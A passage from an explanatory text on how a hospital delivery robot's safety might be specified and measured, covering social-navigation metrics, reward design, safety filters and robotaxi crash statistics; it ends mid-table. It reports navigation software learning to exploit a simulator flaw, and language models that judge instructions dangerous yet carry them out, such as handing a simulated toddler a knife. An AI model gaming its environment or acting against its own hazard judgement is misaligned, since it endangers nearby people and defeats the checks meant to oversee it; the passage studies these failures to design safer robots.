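The medicine robot could obey all four of those hospital rules and still be unwelcome on the ward. It might drive between two nurses who are talking, come up fast behind a patient, or wait at a doorway with its front 20 cm from someone's knees. Passive safety permits waiting that close because the robot is at rest, and it permits driving between the nurses if the robot goes slowly. The robot won't touch the nurses, but they will have to stop talking and watch it go by.

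People can judge a robot's behaviour as unsafe even when it doesn't hit them. In *Robots in the City* (2026), 15 Korean respondents explained what had mattered most when they judged how safe a street with robots felt. A man in his twenties said that a robot on a narrow road seemed to block the way. A woman in her thirties worried about collisions because she couldn't predict where the robots would go. A humanoid robot made her especially uneasy because she couldn't tell what it was for.

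### Eight principles

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) set out eight principles that grew out of a 2022 symposium. They want a robot to reach its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the people and robots around it is no worse, and perhaps better. The table lists each principle with its most usable measure.

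| Principle | What the robot should do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid harming people, other robots and the building | Collisions, smallest distance, time to collision |
| Comfort | Avoid causing annoyance or stress | Ratings, with distance and jerkiness as stand-ins |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going | Ratings, or how soon observers guess the goal |
| Politeness | Be considerate, for example by not cutting people off | Ratings |
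| Social competency | Follow local conventions, such as which side to keep to | A separate check for each convention |
| Understanding other agents | Predict and accommodate what others are doing | Prediction error, or the time everyone needs to reach their goals |
| Proactivity | Take the initiative when two parties block each other | Staged deadlocks, for instance at a lift door |
| Responsiveness to context | Adjust the other seven to the place, the task and the people | None |

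Physical safety is the easiest quality to measure without asking people, although researchers measure it by counting failures, namely collisions and damage. Comfort is by definition a human reaction, and politeness usually needs a human judge. Francis and colleagues recommend 19 metrics that software can calculate from recorded movements, but none directly measures legibility or politeness.

The first seven principles act as extra objectives beside the robot's task, and context sets their weights:

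total = task + w₁ · safety + w₂ · comfort + … + w₇ · proactivity

A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight than one delivering post in the same corridor. The medicine robot makes both kinds of trip, so the weight it gives politeness would have to change with the delivery.

*Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024) objects that lists like this use loosely defined terms, which makes it hard to tell whether a robot complies. The paper derives four requirements from experiments on what makes people uncomfortable: physical safety, perceived safety, natural motion and compliance with social norms. These are easier to test, but an engineer still needs a definition of "natural" before programming it.

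### How norms become numbers

Personal space was the first norm that engineers turned into a number. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall described zones around people, and robot designers often use two of his distances, 0.45 m for intimate space and 1.2 m for personal space. The space compliance metric is the share of the robot's path that lies within a chosen distance of someone, so a lower score is better, despite the name. If the medicine robot passes a standing visitor at half a metre, about 2.2 m of its path lies within 1.2 m of the visitor. That is 4% of a 60 m trip but 22% of the 10 m of path nearest the visitor, so scores from two studies are comparable only if they cover the same stretch of path.

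Hall was describing people who stand and talk to each other, and some buildings are too narrow for his distances. Suppose a visitor and the robot are each 0.5 m wide and each keep 20 cm from the wall of a 2.5 m corridor. They pass with 1.1 m between them, so the robot enters the visitor's personal space even if it leaves as much room as it can.

A planner can use personal space by making floor near people more expensive. For example, each metre of path at a distance d from a person might count as

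1 + 3 · exp(−d²/(2 · 0.6²))

A metre then counts as 3.3 metres at the edge of intimate space, 1.4 at the edge of personal space and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 2 m. Many designers extend the zone further in front of the person. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027) describes a zone that reaches two thirds as far to the side as to the front, and half as far behind. With such a zone, a robot receives a smaller penalty for passing close behind a patient than for passing close in front, although the patient can't see it coming from behind.

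Groups need their own cost because the formula above gives the floor halfway between two nurses standing 2 m apart a lower cost than the floor right beside either of them, so the robot tends to go through the middle of their conversation. A designer can fix this by adding another high-cost area between people who are talking. The robot then has to recognise a conversation, and some researchers use vision-language models for this.

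Conventions about which side to keep to can also be built into a route planner as costs. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues made a robot keep right by changing the cost that the A* algorithm assigns to each step. For every move to a neighbouring cell of the map, their software works out the direction relative to the corridor and looks up the cost in a three-by-three table. Moves to the right have lower costs, so the lowest-cost route keeps to that side.

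Distance alone ignores speed. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use a form of time to collision instead:

t = distance / closing speed

A personal-space metric doesn't account for closing speed, which is how fast the robot and the person approach each other along the line between them. If a visitor stands 1 m in front of the medicine robot, the robot would reach them in 0.67 s at full speed and in 3.3 s at 0.3 m/s, but the metric gives both cases the same score.

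The last group of metrics describes the shape of the motion. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and is high when a robot brakes and restarts abruptly. Path irregularity is the amount of turning beyond what the route requires. For example, a robot that veers 10° left and straightens again in every metre of a straight corridor scores 20° per metre.

### A polite detour that misleads

A robot can follow one principle at the expense of another. Suppose the medicine robot is in the middle of a 2.5 m wide corridor, with the lifts 12 m ahead. It has to stop at the pharmacy hatch, 6 m ahead and 1 m to the left. A visitor is standing against the left wall, 4 m ahead. If the robot drives straight on, it passes 50 cm from the visitor. If it first swings 80 cm to the right, it leaves a polite 1.3 m but appears to be heading for the lifts.

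Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to calculate this in 2013. An observer who expects robots to take short routes will favour the goal that the robot has approached most directly. In a simple form of their model, with distances in metres,

P(goal) ∝ exp(β · (distance to the goal at the start − distance to the goal now))

where β describes how strongly the observer expects short routes. Suppose β is 3 and the visitor first thinks the hatch and the lifts equally likely. When the robot draws level, the visitor gives the hatch a probability of 39% if the robot stayed in the middle and 15% if it took the detour. A visitor who then sets off along the corridor may find the robot turning across in front.

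The robot can keep the detour and announce its turn. Francis and colleagues compare this to restaurant staff calling "corner" before a blind bend. Ikeda and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot that looked where it was going had fewer conflicts with people than one that used turn signals, and a robot that pointed had the fewest. The medicine robot has no head or arm, so it would need a voice or a light.

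### Experiments in corridors

In 2025 Ikeda and colleagues tested how much norms, speed and legibility matter. They filmed Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, coming round a blind corner into a hallway 1.5 m wide and meeting a person head-on. In one video the robot kept right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed where it was going. Three other videos each changed one of these behaviours, so the robot walked down the middle, moved at 1.3 m/s or didn't point. The 166 online participants watched all four videos in random order, rated each one and ranked them.

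Participants ranked the complete version best and the robot in the middle of the hallway worst. They ranked the fast robot and the one that didn't point about equally. They felt less safe with the slow robot in the middle than with the fast robot on the right.

This suggests that norms affect perceived safety more than speed does, but two features of the study's design may exaggerate the effect. Before the test, participants watched a video of people keeping right, which drew attention to that norm. A half-metre-wide robot in the middle of a 1.5 m hallway also leaves only half a metre on each side, so participants may have objected to the lack of room.

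In a study by Jafari and colleagues, 32 volunteers each walked towards a real robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide, for 480 trials in all. In some trials, software steered the robot with a social force model in which the push away from people depended on distance, and in others the push depended on time to collision. In the rest, a hidden operator steered the robot at a fixed speed, although the volunteers believed that it was autonomous in every trial. They rated comfort and smoothness from 1 to 5.

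| Steering | Smallest distance | Shortest time to collision | Comfort (median) | Smoothness (median) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software, by distance | 0.73 m | 0.58 s | 3 | 4 |
| Software, by time to collision | 0.99 m | 1.01 s | 4 | 4 |
| Operator at 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.71 s | 4 | 5 |
| Operator at 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.53 s | 4 | 5 |

Steering by time to collision was more comfortable for people than steering by distance, but it also made the robot slower near them, which may account for part of the benefit. The slower operator scored better than either program, though the medians for comfort don't show the full difference. That operator left people less time to collision than the better program did and about the same distance, so neither quantity explains the result. Jafari and colleagues think the reason is smoothness, but they don't know which features of a movement make it feel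 smooth.

They also proved that their method is stable, in the sense that the robot's speed and similar quantities stay within limits as long as pedestrians' reactions don't add too much energy to the interaction. The proof doesn't rule out collisions, although none occurred in the 320 autonomous trials.

A cautious robot can make people less comfortable. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) reports 200 trials of two programs with ten male students. When the robot steered by time to collision, it nearly stopped just before it reached the pedestrian, because the formula's push away from the person rises from 1 newton at 2.5 s before a collision to 12 newtons at 2 s and 148 newtons at 1.5 s. Some students took the near-stop for hesitation and felt less comfortable. Adding two seconds of prediction to both programs made no significant difference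 to the ratings.

A pilot study with ten people in *Look Further* (2026) supports this. A hidden operator drove a delivery robot towards each participant in a straight corridor, and participants generally rated it lowest when it stopped at a distance. Some felt anxious when it kept to one side throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it would swerve. Participants preferred a robot that started in the middle and moved aside, probably because this showed that it had detected them. The move felt less safe when it came abruptly at 2 m or 4 m, so the researchers chose to start it at 8 m. If the medicine robot meets a visitor walking at 1.1 m/s, the visitor has about three seconds to notice a move that starts at 8 m, and less than one second if it starts at 2 m.

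### When people stop an approaching robot

Ratings depend on how people use a scale, so Gao and colleagues also measured behaviour. A humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked at 0.4 m/s towards 41 seated participants, who pressed a button when it was as close as they found comfortable. The robot held its arms down or in one of three positions that reached up to 45 cm forwards.

Four fifths of the participants let the robot come within 0.88 m when its arms were down, but only within 1.47 m when its arms were straight out. Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the length of the arms accounts for some of the increase. The average stopping distance rose by only 31 to 36 cm, so the robot's hands came closer to people than its front had when its arms were down. The distance that four fifths of participants accepted rose by 59 cm, so the more cautious participants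 reacted to more than the extra length.

The team calculated that a robot could approach a person with its arms out, stop 1.47 m away, lower its arms and continue to 1.10 m while the estimated chance of an intervention stayed at or below 20%. They didn't test how people would react to the arms moving.

They also repeated the approach in a room half as wide. Participants rated it less comfortable and their pupils were larger, but the team detected no change in where participants stopped the robot. People can therefore be quite uncomfortable before they do anything that a robot could detect.

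### What the ratings can support

Someone watching a video can judge whether a robot follows a convention, but the robot isn't approaching them, so Ikeda and colleagues' results are better evidence of whether people find a robot polite than of whether it frightens them. Francis and colleagues regard ratings from people who encounter the robot in person as the best measure, although such studies are expensive and usually small.

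People's comfort in laboratory encounters may depend partly on the robot being new to them. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reports ratings from 32 volunteers, probably the same people who took part in the first hallway experiment. Their average comfort stayed flat over five consecutive encounters, and some people were consistently more comfortable than others. This is some evidence that people don't react differently to a first encounter, but five encounters in one session can't show how a nurse will feel after a year of working near a robot.

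People who are used to a robot can also make it seem safer than it is. Francis and colleagues report that some robots had a good safety record around their developers but then hit visitors. The developers had apparently learned to keep out of the robots' way without noticing it.

Norms also differ between places. The preference for a robot that keeps right would presumably reverse where people keep left. Gao and colleagues recruited mostly from an East Asian university community and warn against treating their distances as thresholds for everyone. Even if the medicine robot approached only people similar to that sample, 200 of them a day, and stopped at a distance that suits four fifths of them, about 40 would want it to stop sooner.

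The people with the most at stake seldom take part in these studies. The volunteers in the larger hallway experiment were 26 years old on average, trusted robots more than most people do, and could all walk. Gao and colleagues' participants all had normal or corrected vision. A blind patient can't see a robot's pointing arm, light or sideways move, and may not hear an electric cart until it is close. A wheelchair user can't step sideways to make room and may already have encountered robots blocking kerb ramps. Francis and colleagues mention that people with different abilities may need different treatment, but a designer would have to adjust the thresholds in their metrics for each group, using data from that group.

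### Whether comfort belongs to safety

Fear can injure people, which is the best argument for counting comfort as part of safety. If the robot comes up fast behind a patient on crutches, the patient may twist round and fall even if the robot never touches them. Francis and colleagues include such cases in their first principle, which covers behaviour that leads people to injure themselves. Discomfort can also reveal near misses that collision counts leave out. When the robot steered by time to collision, comfort ratings tended to be lower in trials with less time to spare, although the correlation was moderate.

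But people's comfort is often a poor guide to danger. The students who disliked the near-stop were facing a robot that was barely moving. In the larger experiment, the operator at 2.8 m/s left people the least time to get out of the way, yet volunteers were at least as comfortable as with the slower program that steered by distance. At that speed, the medicine robot would have about three and a half times the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s. A designer who used comfort to measure safety could raise the score by making the robot move more smoothly, without giving anyone more time to avoid it.

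Combining comfort and safety also causes problems in the planner. If both are part of a single objective, comfort could outweigh the risk of a collision. If both are constraints, the robot couldn't pass anyone in the 2.5 m corridor. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) avoids the first problem by giving people's safety the highest priority and requiring only that discomfort be minimised. Gao and colleagues similarly make physical safety a hard constraint, limit the probability that someone will intervene, and treat discomfort as a cost.

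Keeping comfort and safety separate is the better design, but startling someone is hard to classify because it is a discomfort that can also lead to an injury, such as a broken hip. A designer can include it in the safety constraint by describing the movement that causes it. For example, a rule could require the robot to stay at least three seconds from colliding with anyone who is facing away. Behind a patient walking at 0.5 m/s, the medicine robot would have to slow to about 0.8 m/s by the time it was a metre away. On an urgent run, the robot could pass closer to people and skip its polite detours, but it would still have to follow the three-second rule.

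## Safety learned from data or stated in words

The three-second rule contains one of many numbers someone would have to choose for the medicine robot. A designer can try to avoid choosing them by letting software learn safe movement from rewards or recordings of people, or by giving a foundation model rules in ordinary language. These methods still contain a specification, but it can be harder to find and check than a number in a formula.

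### The price of a collision

In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. Suppose the medicine robot loses 0.01 points for every second a trip takes and 100 points for a collision. Saving 5 seconds is then worth 0.05 points. If p is the extra risk of a collision, taking that risk pays whenever

100p < 0.05

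The robot will therefore take an extra collision risk of up to 1 in 2,000 per trip to save 5 seconds. Over a million trips, that could mean up to 500 more collisions to save about 1,400 hours. Neither penalty looks reckless by itself, and the hospital could easily approve both without working out the collision rate they imply.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend calculating this break-even risk and comparing it with a risk that people accept. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and tested reward functions in this way, with drunk teenage drivers among their points of comparison. Most of the reward functions they tested failed.

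A higher penalty lowers the accepted risk. At 50,000 points, the robot would accept at most a 1 in a million risk to save the same 5 seconds. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and even a careful trip through a crowded ward carries a collision risk of 1 in 4,000. The expected loss is 12.5 points, so the robot scores higher by staying on its charger.

A single penalty also treats all collisions alike. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a slow bump then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and a near miss receives none. Making the penalty depend on impact speed fixes the first problem, but near misses are harder to handle. A designer can reward the robot for keeping its distance, but Knox and colleagues warn against rewarding methods instead of outcomes. At least 13 of the 19 publications did this. One of them penalised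 changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### A limit instead of a price

A designer can set a limit on collisions instead of a price:

maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ d

E is the average over trips, cost is the number of collisions on a trip, and d is the highest average cost the hospital accepts. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this constrained form as the standard way to study safe learning.

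Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty whose weight λ they adjust during training:

score = reward − λ · (cost − d)

They raise λ when the robot collides more often than d allows and lower it when the robot collides less often. Suppose a shortcut through a waiting room saves 5 seconds and carries a collision risk of 1 in 2,000, while the usual route carries none. If d is 1 in 100,000, the robot's best policy is to take the shortcut on 2% of trips. λ settles at 100, which makes the two routes equally attractive. This is the same collision penalty as before, but the limit now determines how often the robot takes the shortcut.

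The patients in the waiting room still face a risk of 1 in 2,000 on those trips, because the constraint applies only to the average. A stricter version could limit the risk on every trip. Someone would still have to choose d and decide what counts as a cost, including whether a fall without contact does.

The constraint also describes how the robot behaves after training, but software that learns by trial and error must make errors during training. Ray and colleagues say that a robot should never injure people while it explores. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well software satisfies constraints while it learns.

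### Sliding along walls

Simulation keeps people safe during training, but the software may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found this in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. A real robot's bump sensors stop it when it touches something, but a simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and the navigation programs learned to cut corners this way. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between positions, even if the line went through a wall, so some paths measured shorter than the shortest possible path.

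To find out how much this mattered, the researchers put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 m by 10 m room and made a digital copy of it. They tested nine programs in 405 runs in the room and 405 in the copy. With the settings of a 2019 competition, nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, so the competition's winner might not have been the best program for a real robot.

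With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one that best matched these nine programs.

It is clearer that the flaw distorted the test than that it harmed the training. On the real robot, the three programs trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 on SPL. The six trained without it scored 0.33 to 0.74, although they had also trained with simulated errors in the robot's movements.

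*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted the fix, turning sliding off so that software "cannot cheat". It allowed 40 collisions before a run counted as a failure. That limit identifies stuck robots, but a robot can hit the furniture dozens of times and still succeed.

For a hospital robot trained in simulation, errors in the simulated people may matter more than errors in the simulated walls. If simulated patients always move aside in time, the robot can learn to drive straight at them.

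### Copying people

Designers can also start from recordings of people who navigate well. In imitation learning, software learns to choose the action that a person chose in a similar situation. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses one such set of recordings, SCAND, in which people steered robots by remote control through crowds on a university campus.

Good demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. If an operator averages one near miss every 50 hours, ten hours of recordings have an 82% chance of containing none. Kim and colleagues note that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures.

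The robot will probably need the missing examples of recoveries and near misses, because it doesn't copy demonstrators perfectly. If each decision has a 1% chance of differing from what the demonstrator would have done, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 60 decisions will differ. The robot may then be closer to a wall than any demonstrator was, and have no example to copy. An operator can record recoveries by starting close to the wall, but can't stage near misses with real patients.

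Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reason for the behaviour, so that the robot can apply it elsewhere. It searches for a reward under which the recorded trajectories would be nearly the best ones. A common model is

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

Each f measures a feature of the trajectory, such as its duration or how close it comes to people. The software picks the weights w that make the recorded trajectories most probable. A positive weight suggests that the demonstrators sought the feature, and a negative weight suggests that they avoided it.

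But a recording doesn't show which feature the person responded to. Suppose an operator always slowed down for patients on crutches, and met them only in the physiotherapy corridor. "Driving fast near crutches" and "driving fast in this corridor" then have the same value in every recording, so the data determine only the sum of their two weights. A robot that puts all the weight on the corridor fits the recordings perfectly and will pass a patient on crutches at full speed anywhere else. The designer can ask the operator what mattered, but that means writing part of the specification by hand.

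### Asking a model about the scene

A foundation model may already have learned from its training data that crutches matter. Munje and colleagues tested how well vision-language models understand scenes with pedestrians. They took 60 clips, each 2.5 seconds long, from SCAND, numbered the pedestrians, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving, and how they and the robot were affecting each other. At least five people answered the same questions for each clip. A model's score is the average share of these people who gave the same answer as the model.

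| Who answered | All questions | Position | Movement | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Best model (OpenAI's o4-mini) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| One person, on average | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The highest possible score was 0.74, because people often disagreed with each other. The best model came close to the hand-written rules, which worked from the pedestrians' estimated positions, and agreed with people slightly more often than one person agreed with the rest. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well beat the rules. But if simple rules about positions do this well on questions about interaction, a robot may not need a large model to answer most of them.

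### Rules in ordinary language

The rules in that comparison were computer code, but a foundation model can also follow rules written in plain language, which a nurse could read. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use "semantic safety" to mean that a robot respects common-sense limits that are too numerous to list, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. To achieve this, they put a "constitution", a list of written rules, at the start of the model's instructions.

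Software generated many of these rules. Given a photograph of an ordinary room, one model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator produced the altered scene. A model then wrote good and bad instructions for that scene and rules against the bad ones.

The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. One question concerns a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway and could put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave without doing so. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time. Automatic revision raised agreement for one constitution from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

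Short, general rules leave more to the model's judgement. Longer, more specific rules worked better when the model had been compromised, but writing them requires anticipating more situations. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ.

Suppose the medicine robot has the rule "Keep clear of wet floors". The model has to tell a wet floor from a polished one, and decide what to do if the corridor is wet from wall to wall and the delivery is urgent. If the robot crosses, its software also needs a lower value for how hard it can brake, which the rule doesn't provide.

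### Recognising danger and acting on it

Models are much better at recognising a described danger than at responding to it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a second version of ASIMOV, based partly on reports from American emergency departments. Given a short text, three leading models from 2025 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score was 74% on the harder question of how an action would change the risk. Two of the three models also did 27% and 40% worse with videos.

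In another test, the models had to point to objects that a robot could handle without breaking a stated limit, such as not lifting more than 20 kg. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

Timing matters most for a moving robot. Jindal and colleagues asked models to identify the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. The best model was off by about 0.75 seconds on average. At full speed, the medicine robot would travel 1.1 m in that time. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on the robot itself, generally scored lower.

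A model can also label an instruction dangerous when asked about it and still carry it out. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) put models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as one where closing a microwave would hit a cat. When asked directly, ten of the twelve vision-language models rated more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. When they controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. In about half the harmful runs, the model's output never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

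The benchmark also tested eight vision-language-action models. They almost never refused, and they caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Further training on the tasks made them more harmful. The tasks were for a robot arm on a table, so the percentages don't apply to driving. But the same gap between judgement and action appeared when Claude models brought a simulated toddler a knife.

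Newer models do better, according to their makers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and can call its navigation software. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when unsure.

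But the company doesn't want anyone to rely on this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's permitted uses, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work in settings such as healthcare. A hospital therefore couldn't use it to keep the medicine robot from hitting patients. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

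### Wider margins for people than for chairs

A designer can use a model to recognise people and leave the decision about speed to a formula. An ordinary safety filter treats a person and a chair of the same size alike. Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAGE*, built one that keeps further from people. A small vision model labels the people in the camera image, and a tracker keeps each label after the person has left the camera's view. The filter then allows only velocities u that satisfy

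v · u ≥ −γh

As with other barrier functions, h is zero at the edge of an obstacle and positive in free space. γ is a positive constant, and v is an arrow defined at each point of the floor. Near an obstacle, the arrow points away from it, and its length is 1.7 at the edge of a person and 0.5 at the edge of an object. A robot heading straight for an obstacle may move no faster than γh/|v|. Close to the edge, the speed allowed towards a person is therefore only 29% of the speed allowed towards a chair at the same h.

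In one experiment, a person walked towards a four-legged robot in a dead end until it had nowhere left to go. When people and objects had the same weight, the robot settled almost exactly in the middle of the remaining space. When the weights were different, it settled 32 cm closer to the wall, away from the person. The robot also navigated a crowded cafeteria.

Yang and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their method still requires someone to write a specification. Their proof assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly and has a fixed heading. The medicine robot can't stop instantly, so the proof doesn't cover it.

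The design still offers some protection when the vision model fails to recognise a person. If the laser detects them, the filter treats them as furniture and avoids them, but leaves them less room.

### Inside the model or outside it

Kim and colleagues argue that robots with foundation models need safeguards outside the model. They distinguish between three kinds of safety:

- **Action safety** is about physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force.
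- **Decision safety** is about whether an action makes sense in context, such as handing someone a knife.
- **Human-centred safety** is about whether people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree.

In this design, separate monitors check the robot's perception, plans and commands for all three kinds of risk. One gate can reject a plan before the robot starts, a second can change any command before it reaches the motors, and the model cannot bypass either.

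This is a strong argument for action safety. As with the passive safety formula, engineers can prove a filter's rule correct once and keep it when they replace the model. The rule also doesn't depend on training data, which contain hardly any serious accidents. *AgenticNav* (2026) uses a simple version of this division. A vision-language model picks a point in the camera image, and a separate program checks a strip of floor in that direction for obstacles.

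The results from *Look Before You Jump In* suggest that separate checks could also help with decisions. If a model labels an instruction risky when asked but carries it out when controlling the robot, a second copy used only to judge whether instructions are risky might catch the mistake. A designer would first have to measure how often that copy rejects harmless instructions.

The best argument for building safety into the model is that a filter can block a bad action but often can't determine what the robot should do instead. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) tested models after training them not to perform certain tasks. Several no longer completed a prohibited task when they had to start it themselves, but finished it when they took over halfway. Others stopped in a harmful way, for example by dropping a bottle. The paper proposes training the model to stop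 and keep hold of the object. A filter that only cut the power might also make the robot drop the bottle, and a better filter would need to interpret the task nearly as well as the model does.

Training can also require few examples. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 examples of following physical limits, and it then broke fewer limits than any of the leading models they had tested. The model could still break some limits, though, and it could fail in a situation unlike those examples.

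A second model is less independent than it looks, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because it may have learned from the same data. Suppose the first model makes a dangerous choice in 1 of 100 difficult situations, and the second misses 1% of dangerous choices. If their errors are independent, a dangerous choice goes undetected in 1 of 10,000 situations. But if the second model misses half of the first one's dangerous choices because both misinterpret the same scenes, one goes undetected in every 200 situations.

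Developers combine the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before it acts and can also trigger separate collision-avoidance systems. So the main disagreement is about which part should override the other. For collisions, the separate system should override the model, because engineers can state the condition exactly and the system can check it many times a second. Developers can then let the model make the robot more cautious, by lowering its speed or widening its margins, but not less cautious.

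This division can't be complete, as the wet floor shows. The filter calculates the medicine robot's stopping distance from an assumed braking rate, and on a wet floor that rate depends on whether the model has detected the water. If it hasn't, the robot keeps the usual 3 m from an approaching visitor, brakes at half the expected rate, and is still moving at almost 0.9 m/s when they meet.

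## Safety as a low rate of injury

A formula for the medicine robot's stopping distance can't tell the hospital how often a corridor is wet and the vision model misses the water. An injury record can, at least indirectly, because it counts everyone the robot hurts, whatever the cause. This suggests a definition that skips the single movement: a robot is safe enough if it injures people less often than some accepted comparison. In symbols,

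k/n ≤ c · h

where k is the number of injuries, n is the exposure, such as miles or trips, and h is the comparison's injury rate. The number c sets how much safer the robot has to be. At c = 1 it only has to match the comparison, and at c = 0.5 it has to injure people half as often.

A planner can't check a movement against the requirement of a low injury rate, and the injury record exists only after people have been hurt. Comparisons based on that record also depend on what the person making them decides to count.

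### What to count

Driverless taxis have by far the best crash data, so they show most clearly how much these decisions matter. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same cities. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone reports even a minor injury, and as a serious one if the police record an incapacitating injury or a death. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes and 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. Minor injuries are common enough that their rate can be estimated quickly, but they matter less than serious ones.

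People also report a smaller share of their crashes than companies do. Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half, before comparing it with its own.

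The unit of exposure can change the result too. If the medicine robot takes a long detour through an empty basement, its injury rate per mile falls although no delivery has become safer, so a hospital should count injuries per delivery. Robotaxis also add miles by driving empty between passengers. If a fleet injures 30% fewer people per mile than human drivers do but drives 43% more miles, the number of injuries stays about the same.

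Crash rates can mislead in a similar way, depending on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company reports its own crashed vehicles, so if its rate were compared with the first figure, a fleet that matched human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

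Which human drivers Waymo is compared with makes little difference, at least for insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used a closer comparison group, people who drive for ride-hailing services in San Francisco. A comparison with only careful drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

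How much safer a self-driving car appears than human drivers depends heavily on where it drives. Waymo reports similar injury-crash rates for its cars in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human rates it uses for comparison are 6.71 and 1.95, so its cars' rate is 90% lower in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

Finally, whoever calculates the injury rate has to decide whether to count crashes that others caused. Waymo includes them, as long as something touched its car and the car wasn't parked. This matches how police count vehicles, but it leaves out harm without contact, such as when passengers fall because their bus braked for a robot. Liability claims are narrower still, since they tend to leave out crashes for which the company owes nothing.

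### Pedestrians and cyclists

The main peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers. Over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, it found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers would have had. The largest reduction was 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

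Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles. The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint that covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes, judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's reportable crashes with those in police records. The table shows both results.

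| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian crashes | 7 | 1 |
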